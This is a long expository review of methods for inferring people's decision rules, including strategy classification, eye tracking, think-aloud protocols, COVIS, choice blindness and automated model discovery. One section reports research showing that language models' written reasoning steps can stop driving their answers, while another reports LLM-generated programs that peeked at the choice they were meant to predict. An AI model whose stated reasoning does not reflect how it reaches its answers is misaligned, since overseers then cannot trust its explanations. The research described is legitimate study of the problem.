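Rules that lead to the same choices may still take different amounts of time. Suppose the investigator adds pairs in which both applicants have a good repayment history and a good income, but differ in how long they have held their jobs. A take-the-best user has to check three cues on these pairs instead of one. If looking up a cue for both applicants and comparing the two values takes three steps, and choosing takes one more, the number of steps rises from 4 to 10. Someone who adds up the weights 8, 4, 2 and 1 checks all four cues every time, and should take about the same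 time on every pair.

Andreas Glöckner's multiple-measure method builds such predictions into strategy classification. For each type of pair i, a rule specifies a relative duration tᵢ, and the method fits

ln(time) = μ + R × tᵢ + random variation

The average μ, the amount of variation and the size of the effect R are adjustable. Weighted adding has the same tᵢ for every type, so it doesn't need R. The method treats confidence ratings the same way. Take-the-best users should be more confident when the deciding cue is more valid, and people who add should be more confident when the totals are further apart. The investigator multiplies the likelihoods of the choices, times and ratings and penalises the adjustable values as before.

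Distinguishing rules by response times takes many decisions if the differences in time are small. Suppose half the pairs require one cue and half require three, and a take-the-best user takes d standard deviations longer on the three-cue pairs. If the average and spread of the times are known, each decision adds about d²/8, on average, to the natural log of the likelihood ratio against a rule that predicts equal times. The investigator then needs about 24 decisions to reach 20 to 1 at d = 1, and about 96 at d = 0.5.

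The method also depends on assumptions about what takes time. People may combine cues at a glance and slow down only when the cues conflict. Their choices would match those of someone who adds up weights deliberately, so response times and confidence may be the main evidence that they applied the rule implicitly. A rival process with matching steps of equal duration would still produce the same response times, as Anderson argued about mental images.

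### What people look at

Researchers can also record which information people look up before they choose. One technique hides each cue behind a box on a screen and logs the order in which people open the boxes. Someone using take-the-best should open the most valid cue for both options and stop if the two values differ. Someone using equal weighting might go through all of one option's cues and then all of the other's.

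An officer who never opens the box showing an applicant's income cannot have relied on it, so a closed box is strong evidence that a fact was not used. An opened box is weaker evidence that the fact was used, because people can read a fact and ignore it. Having to open boxes one at a time may also push people towards step-by-step rules that they would not otherwise use. Eye tracking avoids this problem because all the information stays visible.

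Boksem, Fattobene and colleagues combined eye tracking with strategy classification in a preliminary paper, *Loan officers’ decision strategies*. They showed 42 professional loan officers at a large Dutch bank 30 pairs of companies and asked which company in each pair was the better candidate for a loan. Each company came with 12 cues, such as its debt ratios and the track record of its management. Afterwards the officers rated each cue's importance, and the researchers used these ratings to work out what take-the-best and weighted adding predicted for each officer.

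The best-fitting rule was weighted adding for 62% of the officers, equal weighting for 21% and take-the-best for 14%. Take-the-best and equal weighting tied for the remaining officer. On average, an officer's best-fitting rule correctly predicted 84% of their choices. But for about half of the officers, the evidence favoured that rule over the runner-up by less than three to one.

The choice of pairs partly explains this. Boksem and colleagues used a senior loan officer's weights to work out what each rule would choose, then excluded every pair on which take-the-best agreed with either adding rule. Because each pair offered only two companies, the adding rules had to agree with each other on all 30 pairs. They could predict different choices only where an officer's own ratings differed enough from the senior officer's. The design was therefore good for distinguishing take-the-best from adding,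 but a poor test of which adding rule an officer used.

The eye-tracking results support the conclusion that most officers used a lot of information. On average they fully inspected 10.6 of the 12 cues. The results fit less well for the officers whose choices looked like take-the-best. Under the senior officer's ranking, that rule required only one to three cues per pair, yet these officers fully inspected an average of 9.3. They also read the cues mostly in on-screen order instead of starting with the most important. They may have read nearly everything and then based their choice on one cue, which would produce the same choices as take-the-best without its limited search.

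The result also differs from some studies of other professions. Boksem and colleagues cite work in which take-the-best was the most common rule among experienced burglars, police officers and airport customs officers. They suggest that commercial lending is slower, involves more complicated information and requires people to justify their judgments, which might encourage lenders to weigh all the information.

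### Thinking aloud

Investigators can also ask people to say what they are thinking as they decide. In *Verbal reports as data* (1980), K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can voice the thoughts already passing through their minds without changing them much, though it may slow them down. Asking people to explain themselves is riskier because it gives them something extra to think about. Boksem and colleagues describe a 1985 experiment that combined thinking aloud with information boards. Loan officers relied more on rules that ignore trade-offs when the task was larger, and more on compensatory rules when the candidate companies were similar.

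In *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) tested whether think-aloud records change the rule an investigator infers. Their 72 participants thought aloud while making 19 choices between gambles. A language model then wrote candidate rules for each person as short computer programs, using either the choices alone or both the choices and the transcripts. The researchers scored the programs on ten choices the model had not seen.

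Programs based on both sources predicted those choices better on average and for 59.7% of the participants. For 69.4%, the family of the best program also changed. The most common change was from programs that directly compare the values of two gambles to programs that first combine the gains, losses and probabilities within each gamble.

The better predictions suggest that the transcripts contain useful information about how people decided. The 69.4% is harder to interpret because searches like these involve chance, and Xie and colleagues do not report how often two searches based on choices alone would assign the same person to different families. The two families are also similar, since both end by comparing the gambles' values.

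### When people change rules

Most of these methods assume that a person follows one rule throughout. Suppose someone makes 30 choices, and take-the-best and weighted adding predict different options each time. The person uses take-the-best for the first 15 choices and weighted adding for the rest, with one slip in each half. Each rule matches exactly 15 choices, so the person appears to be guessing. A model with a switch halfway through has only two mismatches and makes the choices about 690,000 times as likely as guessing does. The switch could have happened at any of 29 places and in either direction, so a fair comparison divides this figure by 58, which leaves odds of about 12,000 to 1 in favour of the switch.

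In 2019, Lee, Gluck and Walsh developed Bayesian models that look for switches in strategy, using records of information search as well as choices. Hough, Gluck and Lee applied these models to an experiment in which people learned to sort faces into categories, and reported in *Strategy Inference and Switch Detection Method Generalizes to Category Learning* that the approach carried over to this task.

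### Searching for rules that nobody listed

An investigator who doesn't want to depend on a list of candidate rules can have a computer search for the rule. One approach is to train a small neural network to predict a person's choices and then study how it does so. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) used recurrent networks, which carry information forward from one choice to the next, with only one to four units. Researchers can plot how each outcome changes the state of a network that small. Another approach is to have a program search for short equations that reproduce what a trained network does.

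Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an automated science of the mind*, review this work and warn that automated searches can produce different programs with indistinguishable behaviour. They suggest testing the programs against brain recordings, which might reflect internal quantities that many of the programs include, such as how surprising a reward was. Radmard, Bays and Lengyel (2025), in *Setting up for failure*, made a related comparison. They trained networks to make the same errors as people and animals, and the networks' internal dynamics matched some qualitative features of recordings from macaques.

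A search that rewards only prediction can also find programs that no person could be following. Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, had a language model write and revise programs for a planning task. They normally pruned redundant parameters and rejected programs that broke basic requirements. In one set of runs without either safeguard, the average BIC fell from 221 to 158 (lower is better), but 17.8% of the accepted programs gave different answers to identical inputs, and 2.5% used the choice they were meant to predict.

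The search sometimes found a valid program that rivalled the standard model. In one task, 386 people chose repeatedly among three options, and the option that paid best changed every 15 trials. The standard model explains differences between people by how strongly they react to good and bad surprises. The program that Kwon and colleagues found has a single learning rate and lets the values of unchosen options fade, so it explains these differences by how quickly people forget. It fitted better than the standard model, and it makes the new prediction that people should be slower to pick the new best option after a change if they have not chosen it for a long time.

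Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, also automated the experiments. Their system, AutoCog, uses language models to write two competing theories as programs, design choices on which they disagree, collect answers from people online, and replace the theory that does worse. They tested it on simulated deciders that used take-the-best, equal weighting or weighted adding, and started the search from other rules. After five rounds, the better of the two final theories predicted almost the same choice frequencies as the true rule. But when a language model compared the final theories' mechanisms with the true rules, it rated their similarity at only 0.70 out of 1 on average, so AutoCog was better at reproducing the choices than at finding the process behind them.

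With 250 human participants, AutoCog arrived at a version of weighted adding in which each cue's weight is its validity raised to a power, γ:

weight = validity^γ

The rule is equal weighting when γ is 0 and ordinary weighted adding when γ is 1. As γ grows, the most valid cue increasingly dominates. With the four validities in the loan example, γ = 9 is enough to give the same choice as take-the-best on every possible pair.

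This rule predicted choices better than a theory in which people switch between take-the-best and weighted adding from trial to trial. It also outperformed all three standard rules on data from an older experiment. Two other research teams had independently found a similar rule with different methods. If this rule is right, sorting people into three types partly reflects where researchers draw lines along a continuous scale. A person with a high γ would look like a take-the-best user without stopping at the first difference.

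A second run used graded ratings instead of yes-or-no cues, and two theories had the same average error to three decimal places. One was that extra points matter less when a rating is already high, and the other was that people only check whether each rating passes a threshold. Jagadish and colleagues chose the diminishing-returns theory because the threshold theory predicted nearly even odds for 54% of the pairs, compared with 20% for the diminishing-returns theory.

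A follow-up tested the chosen theory, diminishing returns, on new participants, who preferred an advantage at the low end of the scale to an equal one at the high end 58% of the time. This counts against ordinary weighted adding but is weaker evidence against the threshold theory. In one of the example pairs, option A had ratings of 1 and 4 where option B had 0 and 5, and someone who only checks whether each rating is at least 1 would also choose A. The follow-up compared diminishing returns directly with the three standard rules but not with the threshold theory.

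A detailed answer can rule out more candidate rules than a choice between two options. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) examines wrong answers to visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other, then apply it to a new grid. The researchers started with a program that solves the puzzle correctly and had a language model suggest small edits that might explain a particular wrong answer. They kept an edited program only if it reproduced every cell of that answer.

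The method accounted for 49% of the human errors analysed, and for between 51% and 63% of the errors of two open language models, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did. In one puzzle, solvers should have coloured the least common shape red. The most frequent wrong answer matched the output of a program that picked the rightmost shape, which works for the first two examples but not the third. About 21% of the human errors that the method could explain came from rules like this one, which fit only some of the examples.

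LeGris and colleagues found a median of two different programs for each human error they could explain, even though a program had to reproduce the whole grid. One program might fix a colour in advance, while another calculates it and gets the same result. These programs may well produce different grids from another starting grid, so giving the solver a second test for the same puzzle could show which one fits.

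## How reliably explicit and implicit rule use can be told apart

Two officers can follow the same postcode rule, one explicitly and the other implicitly, and reject the same people. Psychologists have studied the difference between explicit and implicit rule use mainly with *category-learning tasks*, in which people sort simple figures into groups and learn from feedback.

### Category-learning tasks and COVIS

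In a typical task, a person sees lines of different lengths and angles and presses a key to put each one in category A or B. If the experimenters plot every line as a point on a chart, with length running across and angle running up, a boundary separates the As from the Bs. It can have several shapes:

- A *one-dimensional* boundary is a straight line parallel to one side of the chart. For example, short lines are A and long ones are B, whatever their angle.
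- A *two-part* boundary has a vertical and a horizontal edge that meet at a corner. Lines that are both short and steep are A, and all others are B.
- A *diagonal* boundary slopes across the chart. A longer line can still be A if it is steep enough, so the person has to weigh length against angle.

A bank's minimum income requirement is a one-dimensional boundary. If the bank also requires three years in the same job, the boundary has two parts. If a long time in the job can make up for a low income, the boundary is diagonal. A bank could easily write that last rule as a points system, but people find it much harder to describe a diagonal boundary between groups of lines that differ in length and angle, because length and angle have no common unit.

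COVIS ("competition between verbal and implicit systems") is a theory that F. Gregory Ashby and three colleagues published in 1998. It proposes an explicit system, which tests rules that people can put into words, and a procedural system, which gradually links responses to regions of the chart. The explicit system can handle one-dimensional and two-part rules. People rely on it at first, and the procedural system takes over if no such rule works well enough. More than a hundred publications have reported supporting evidence, much of it from experiments in which a change such as delayed feedback harms the learning of diagonal boundaries more than the learning of one-dimensional ones.

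Researchers running these experiments need to know that people used the strategy that suited the task. They check with *decision-bound analysis*, a form of likelihood-based strategy classification. They fit each kind of boundary to a person's answers, along with models of random guessing. For a single straight boundary, the probability of answering A is

P(A) = Φ(h / σ)

Here h is how far the figure lies on the A side of the boundary, σ is the amount of noise, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the ratio into a probability. Mistakes should therefore be most common near the boundary. Researchers usually pick the model with the lowest BIC. They label the person procedural if that model's boundary is diagonal, and explicit if it is one-dimensional or two-part.

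Labeling rule use as explicit or implicit requires inferring a boundary from a person's answers, then inferring from that boundary which system produced them. The second inference could be wrong even if the boundary fits the answers perfectly, because someone might learn to separate short lines from long ones by feel.

### Recovering known strategies

In *Due process in dual process*, Edmunds, Milton and Wills (2018) used model recovery to test whether the standard analysis finds the right boundary. They simulated people who used each kind of boundary, added various amounts of noise, and ran the analysis on the simulated answers.

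| Correct boundary in the task | Boundary the simulated person used | One-dimensional label | Two-part label | Diagonal label | Guessing label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | One-dimensional | 99% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Diagonal | Two-part | 14% | 48% | 38% | 0% |
| Diagonal | Diagonal | 5% | 6% | 83% | 6% |
| One-dimensional | One-dimensional | 97% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| One-dimensional | Two-part | 95% | 4% | 0% | 1% |
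| One-dimensional | Diagonal | 98% | 0% | 0% | 2% |

In the diagonal task, the analysis labelled more than a third of the two-part users as procedural. In the one-dimensional task, it labelled nearly all the diagonal users as explicit and identified none of them correctly.

The choice of stimuli explains much of this. In the one-dimensional task, a steep diagonal boundary can separate the two categories perfectly, just as a vertical one can. Edmunds and colleagues simulated the best-performing version of each strategy, so the simulated diagonal users were about as hard to detect as possible. Someone with a flatter boundary would be easier to detect but would also make more mistakes. In the diagonal task, a well-placed two-part boundary classifies most of the lines people see the same way as the diagonal.

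The BIC penalty favours the simpler model. A one-dimensional boundary has two adjustable values, a diagonal one has three, and a two-part one has up to four. With 600 answers, each extra value adds ln 600, or about 6.4 points, to a model's BIC score. A two-part rule with four values must therefore make the answers about 24 times as likely as the diagonal model does to match its BIC score.

Telling explicit from implicit rule use also depends on which candidate rules researchers consider. In 2014, J. David Smith and colleagues reported an experiment in which people received feedback either after every answer or after every six. Deferring the feedback did not affect learning of a one-dimensional boundary but eliminated learning of a diagonal one. This fits COVIS, but the researchers' candidate rules did not include a two-part rule.

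Edmunds and colleagues closely reproduced these results with simulated people who all used explicit rules. In the condition with a diagonal boundary and immediate feedback, the analysis labelled 16 of the 21 simulated people procedural, although all 16 had used a two-part rule. The researchers chose the simulated people by trial and error to match the published results, so the simulation shows that explicit rules could have produced the original findings but gives little indication of how likely it is that they did.

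### Adding test cases and candidate rules

In *Identifying Strategy Use in Category Learning Tasks*, Donkin, Newell and colleagues (2014) examined the same problem with 62 psychology students. The students learned to sort lines into four categories separated by diagonal boundaries. After 400 training trials, they sorted familiar lines mixed with 125 new ones, and received no corrections on the new ones. The new lines came from the corners and centre of the chart, where the candidate strategies often lead to different answers.

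The standard method compared one implicit model, the diagonal model, with two rule-based models, using only the familiar lines. It classified 89% of the students as using an implicit strategy. Donkin and colleagues then used all the lines and compared 12 implicit models with 14 rule-based ones, classifying a student only if one class of models had a probability above 90%. They classified 48% of the students as implicit and 29% as rule-based, and left 23% undetermined.

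Part of this fall comes from requiring stronger evidence. An implicit model still fitted best for 40 of the 62 students (65%), but only 30 of those 40 passed the 90% threshold.

The new lines and the extra models worked best together, as the number of students best fitted by a rule shows:

| Candidate models | Familiar lines only | Familiar and new lines |
|---|---|---|
| Standard set | 9 | 5 |
| Full set | 13 | 21 |

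Donkin and colleagues also give the standard figure as seven instead of nine, but the pattern is the same with either number. With the standard models, adding more informative cases reduced the number of rule users found, presumably because few students used either rule on the list.

The answers in the corners give more direct evidence that students used rules. A short, steep line might satisfy both "short lines are A" and "steep lines are B". Some students seemed to guess between A and B and ignored the other two categories. A student judging by similarity should have favoured whichever category was closer, and a confused student should have guessed among all four.

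The overall split still depends heavily on the penalty for adjustable values. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) adds 2 points per value, compared with about 5.5 under BIC for a test of this length. The rule-based models had five to nine such values and the implicit ones two to six, so the lighter penalty favoured the rule-based models. Under AIC, clear rule users rose from 18 to 34 and clear implicit users fell from 30 to 18. When Donkin and colleagues simulated 62 people with one of the implicit models, no rule-based model fitted any of them better. But they did not run the reverse check on simulated rule users, so it is unknown how many of those the analysis would have labelled implicit.

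These labels have also influenced conclusions about brain damage. In 2009, Schnyer and colleagues labelled all 11 healthy volunteers implicit, but only 6 of 13 patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, and concluded that the patients chose poor strategies. Donkin and colleagues suggest that many of the volunteers may also have used rules, but more effective ones.

### The case for COVIS

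COVIS researchers use the diagonal model as a statistical tool, not as a description of what happens in someone's head. Ashby and Valentin (2018), in *The Categorization Experiment*, cite evidence that people do not learn boundaries in diagonal tasks at all. They expect the model to fit a procedural user better than a rule or guessing model would. That is reasonable, but the diagonal model may also fit two-part users best, so its fit alone cannot distinguish them from procedural users.

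Ashby and Valentin also defend BIC's penalty for extra parameters. Without it, a one-dimensional model could never beat a diagonal one, which can set its slope to match. In their example, a one-dimensional model with a BIC of 605 beats a diagonal model with 608. That three-point gap corresponds to odds of about 4.5 to 1, or a probability of 82%, so Donkin and colleagues would have left that person undetermined.

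Hélie, Turner and colleagues (2016), in *Trial-by-trial identification of categorization strategy using iterative decision-bound modeling*, argue that the labels have proved useful because they fit more than 20 known differences between rule-based and diagonal tasks. They also extended the analysis to people who change strategy partway, and tested it on simulated people who guessed at first, then used a one-dimensional rule, then a diagonal boundary. Even when 40% of the answers were random, the method identified the first change correctly in at least 95% of runs. The later change was harder to find. In one set of 100 runs at that noise level, the method detected it in 45 and identified it correctly in only one. None of the simulated people used a two-part rule, so the results do not address the confusion that Edmunds and colleagues found.

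Other evidence for COVIS depends less directly on labelling individuals. Ashby and Valentin report that swapping the response keys disrupts performance in diagonal tasks but not in one-dimensional ones, as expected if the procedural system ties each line to a movement. Critics answer that diagonal tasks are more complex, so almost any disturbance might affect them more. *Dissociations between rule-based and information-integration categorization* (Ashby, Smith and Rosedahl, 2020) derives two predictions that distinguish this explanation from COVIS, and reports that a wide range of published data strongly favours two systems.

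Another group of critics uses *state-trace analysis*, which plots performance on one task against performance on another across conditions. If the points fall on a single rising curve, one underlying variable can explain both. Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019) reanalysed many published differences and found them consistent with one variable. Ashby (2019), in *State-trace analysis misinterpreted and misapplied*, objected to their use of the method, and *State-trace analysis — Misrepresented and misunderstood* (2020) defends it. Dunn, Kalish and Newell (2014), in *State-trace analysis can be an appropriate tool*, hold that no statistical procedure can settle the number of systems, because nobody has defined "system" suitably.

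An investigator trying to tell whether someone applied a rule explicitly may not need to know how many learning systems people have. A single system could produce both rules that people can state and habits that they can't.

### Artificial grammars and tests of awareness

An older dispute concerns rules that people seem to learn without knowing there is anything to learn. In 1967, the psychologist Arthur Reber had people memorise strings of letters generated by an *artificial grammar*, a set of rules for which letters can follow which. He then told them that the strings followed rules and asked them to judge whether new strings followed the same rules. They did much better than chance. People in such experiments can usually say little about the grammar, and Reber argued that they had learned its abstract rules unconsciously.

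Critics pointed out that people can do well without knowing the grammar. Some pairs of letters occur often in grammatical strings and others never do, so a person can reject a string because one pair looks wrong. In 1990, Pierre Perruchet and Chantal Pacteau found that people who had studied only the permitted pairs judged new strings about as well as people who had studied whole strings. A person who relies on pairs may be fully aware of them and still truthfully deny knowing any grammar.

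In 1994, David Shanks and Mark St. John set out two criteria for a fair test of awareness. Under the *information criterion*, the test must measure the knowledge that produced the performance. Under the *sensitivity criterion*, it must be able to detect all the relevant conscious knowledge. They concluded that studies claiming unconscious learning had generally failed to meet both criteria.

Suppose an investigator asks a loan officer whether she has a rule about postcodes, and she says no. If she has been using a list of street names, the question fails the information criterion. If the investigator asks her months later, without showing her any files, she may have forgotten things she was aware of when she made her decisions, so the question fails the sensitivity criterion.

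Asking people to pick out familiar letter pairs detects more knowledge than asking them to describe the rules. However, correct choices do not prove that the knowledge was conscious, because people may recognize a pair as familiar without knowing why.

Evidence from amnesia is also disputed. In 1992, Barbara Knowlton and colleagues found that amnesic patients judged whether strings were grammatical about as well as other people did, but were worse at recognising strings they had studied. This suggests that the two abilities rely on separate kinds of memory. Annette Kinder and Shanks later reproduced the pattern in a single neural network by lowering its learning rate.

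The criteria also bear on the category-learning dispute. In an experiment published in 2015 by Edmunds and colleagues, many people described using explicit rules even though decision-bound analysis labelled them procedural. Edmunds and colleagues argue that verbal reports tend to miss conscious rules, so the reports should, if anything, underestimate how many people use such rules. But they accept that asking people for a description may itself prompt them to produce something that sounds like a rule, or to confabulate one.

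### Stepwise and skip-step reasoning in small transformers

With a language model, an investigator can change a written step and see whether the answer changes. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, did this with small transformers that they trained from scratch on chains of arithmetic such as

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The arithmetic is modulo 97, so numbers wrap around after 96 and −1 becomes 96. Wang and colleagues define two extreme ways of reaching the answer:

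- In *stepwise reasoning*, the answer is always the correct result of the written middle step, whatever the original problem was.
- In *skip-step reasoning*, the answer is always the correct result of the original problem, whatever the middle step is.

A stepwise model and a skip-step model both answer 96 here. To tell them apart, the researchers replaced the first number in the middle step with a random one. If 18 becomes 50, a stepwise model answers 31 (50 − 19), while a skip-step model still answers 96. They measured how often the model's most likely answer stayed the same after the replacement.

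Stepwise reasoning resembles explicit rule use, although the model writes an intermediate result rather than the rule itself. Skip-step reasoning resembles implicit rule use accompanied by a correct explanation that the model doesn't use to reach its answer.

Wang and colleagues corrupted some of the training problems and some of the middle steps, but kept the original correct answers. A model trained on data without errors could score perfectly with either stepwise or skip-step reasoning, and it learned the stepwise kind. Models still reasoned stepwise when few middle steps were wrong. Above a certain rate of wrong steps, which depended on how many problems were also corrupted, they shifted sharply towards skip-step reasoning.

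The change could also happen during a single training run. With errors in 1% of problems and 10% of middle steps, the model first learned the format and then reasoned stepwise, with about 90% accuracy. It then entered a mixed phase, giving nearly random answers whenever the problem and the middle step disagreed, before settling on skip-step reasoning with about 99% accuracy. When both error rates were 10%, the model stayed in the mixed phase. With errors in 10% of problems and 1% of middle steps, it settled on stepwise reasoning.

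Wang and colleagues attribute the early tendency toward stepwise reasoning to simplicity, since the middle step contains one operation and the problem contains two. When they made the problems harder by adding a third operation, it took more errors in the middle steps before models began to skip those steps. Capacity also mattered, as a model with five layers instead of three moved to skip-step reasoning much sooner.

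These networks are tiny, and the experiments did not include reinforcement learning, which developers use to train large models to reason. But the results make it plausible that a model's written steps can stop influencing its answers while it becomes more accurate. In a similar case, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, produced correct sums that seldom matched the steps it had written.

### Reducing the error

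Researchers on both sides of the COVIS dispute recommend tasks in which the wrong strategy produces low scores. Someone using a one-dimensional rule can get about 75% right in a typical diagonal task, so the cutoffs of 50%, 65% or 70% used in some experiments could let such people through. Donkin and colleagues' results also support testing people on cases from the whole chart after training, without corrections that might teach them a new strategy. The candidate strategies should include two-part rules and any other rules participants describe.

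Edmunds and colleagues recommend running recovery simulations for each planned experiment. The error rates can then help to correct the results. Suppose everyone in a diagonal task uses either a two-part or a diagonal boundary, and p is the true share of diagonal users. With the error rates in their simulation, the share labelled diagonal should be

0.83p + 0.38(1 − p)

If the analysis labels 60% of people diagonal, the corrected share, p, is about 49%. The accuracy of this correction depends on how well the simulation matches the noise and strategies of real people. The correction also doesn't identify which people were mislabeled.

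When classifying individuals, researchers can report the probability of each strategy and leave unclear cases unclassified. They can also check whether AIC and BIC select the same model, and publish every answer so that others can try different models.

Verbal reports are most useful when researchers collect them soon after the decisions and ask about the specific features people used. Edmunds and colleagues suggest that when two models fit about equally well, researchers should prefer the one closer to what the person reported. That preference would be circular if the report's accuracy were in question. A safer approach is to turn the report into a precise rule and test whether the rule predicts the person's answers to new cases, although a successful prediction would not prove that the person had the rule in mind while deciding.

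## How well people report what drove their choices

Investigators often want to use a loan officer's account of her reasons, so they need to know how often such accounts are right. Psychologists have tested this by secretly influencing a choice, or by working out how much weight each factor carried in a series of choices, and then asking people why they chose as they did.

### Stockings and outside observers

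In the best-known experiment, reported in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), 52 shoppers looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best quality. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when interviewers asked why, and nearly everyone said no when asked directly whether it had mattered.

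People also reported being influenced by things that made no difference. Students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out had no detectable effect on the emotional impact students reported, but 86% of those who read the description said it had increased the impact.

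Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in these experiments explained their decisions by judging whether a factor was a plausible cause of that kind of response, not by looking back at how they had decided. If so, an outsider with the same general knowledge should give the same answers as the person who made the decision.

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this prediction. Women read a long file about an applicant for a counselling job. The experimenters varied five facts, including whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent academic credentials or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each fact had affected each rating. Observers who had not read the file said how facts like these would affect such ratings.

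| Rating | Correlation of readers' reports with true effects | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The readers were right about what had affected their intelligence ratings, but the observers were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed a stricter test of awareness to distinguish grounded self-reports from good guesses. It requires people's reports to be more accurate than those of observers who have only a general description of the situation.

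### Objections to the early experiments

One objection is that a difference between groups does not show what influenced each person's choice. In another of the experiments, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later named a detergent. Memorising such pairs raised the share of students who gave the target answer, in this case "Tide", from 10% to 20%. The students almost never mentioned the pairs and gave other reasons, such as their mother using Tide. But if 10% would have given the target answer anyway, the pairs made no difference to about half of those who gave it, and their explanations may have been true. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller made a similar criticism in 1978. Each participant sees only one condition, so they can't compare conditions as the experimenter can.

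Nisbett and Wilson partly allowed for this. For each of eight target words, they divided the number of students who reported an influence by the estimated number whom the word pairs had actually influenced. The result ranged from 0 to 244%, so even across the whole group, far too few students reported an influence for some words and far too many for others.

The evidence from the job applicant study is weaker than it looks, because each correlation is based on only five facts. The usual 95% interval around a correlation of 0.14 would therefore run from about −0.85 to 0.91. The correlations also use averages, so they cannot show whether the readers who disliked the applicant for spilling coffee were the ones who said so.

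Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged several problems. They had chosen many of the situations because they expected people to be wrong. However, their own predictions about what would matter were no more accurate than the participants' reports. A factor could have contributed to a response without being its most important cause. Shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. People might also report more accurately if experimenters told them beforehand to pay attention to how they were deciding.

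*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the usual interpretation of the stocking study confuses introspection of a decision process with knowledge of what caused that process. On this view, a shopper might know that she compared the weave and chose the pair that seemed finest, without knowing why the last pair seemed finest. Her report would then be true but incomplete, and it would not indicate that she might choose differently if someone rearranged the stockings.

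### Choice blindness

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch individuals giving false explanations. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and sometimes asked why they had chosen it. On three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the rejected photograph instead.

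People noticed 46 of the 354 switches (13%) at the time. This count excludes two people who saw through the trick because of flawed presentations. Including switches that people identified only afterwards, the total was no more than 26%. Even people who had unlimited time and saw dissimilar faces noticed at most 27% of the switches at the time. Of the people who noticed none, 84% thought they would have spotted such a switch.

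Some people explained their choice by citing a feature that only the rejected face had, which cannot have been their original reason. Others cited a feature of the face they had chosen, such as a smile, even though the woman in the photograph they were holding looked solemn. Independent raters compared explanations from switched and ordinary trials and found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty. Confidence and detail are therefore poor evidence that an explanation is true.

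Later studies found very different detection rates:

- *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* reports that people in Singapore noticed 16.9% of switches at the time in a computerised version.
- In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, about 10% of adolescents detected a manipulation at the time, but more than half did so in retrospect. About half or more of the children detected one immediately in most conditions.
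- *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* gives a rate of 18.9% at the time and 60.9% at any point.
- *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* gives overall rates of 34% for neutral faces and 18% for sad ones.

The gap between immediate and later detection suggests that some people notice a switch but don't mention it. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two computerised experiments. Each person made 30 choices, and the computer showed the rejected picture after eight of them. At the end, the experimenters explained the manipulation and asked people to pick out the switched pairs.

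| | Colour photographs (41 people) | Black-and-white faces (23 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Switches people mentioned at the time | 56% | 60% |
| Unmentioned switches they later identified | 83% | 29% |
| Other pairs they wrongly identified as switched | 3% | 9% |

People's pupils also widened more after switches than on ordinary trials, even when they did not mention the switch. In the first experiment, ten people never objected aloud. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing the picture they were shown. They knew they had not chosen it, so they were playing along rather than confabulating.

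The evidence that people noticed switches without mentioning them is much stronger for the colour photographs than for the faces, since people never identified most of the unmentioned face switches. Some people may have worked out which pairs were switched only when they saw both pictures again. People may also have different reasons for keeping quiet about a computer's apparent error than about a photograph an experimenter has just handed them.

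Choice blindness experiments are also weak evidence about how accurately people explain their real choices. On a switched trial, people explain a choice they did not make, so there is no rule behind that choice for the explanation to match. Johansson and colleagues raised the possibility that ordinary explanations are often confabulated too, because they sounded so similar to those given on switched trials, but true and invented explanations can sound alike. Johansson and colleagues were also sure that most people would have spotted the switches immediately if they had been told to look for them.

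### Stating moral principles

Psychologists have also tested whether people can state the principles that their moral judgments follow. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, examined three:

- *Action*: causing harm by acting is worse than causing it by failing to act.
- *Intention*: harming someone as a means to a goal is worse than harming them as a foreseen side effect.
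- *Contact*: harm that involves touching the victim is worse than harm that does not.

Suppose a runaway trolley is heading towards five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track where one man stands. If the side track leads away from the five, the man's death is a side effect of saving them. If the side track loops back towards the five, and the trolley stops only because it hits the man, his death is the means of saving them. Someone who condemns only the second diversion is judging in line with the intention principle, whether or not they can state it.

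When people justified their judgments, they generally cited the action and contact principles but not the intention principle. Cushman and colleagues concluded that some moral principles are available to conscious reasoning and others are not. *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007) used a large online sample to study the principle of double effect, which, like the intention principle, distinguishes means from side effects. It also found that people's justifications did not match their judgments.

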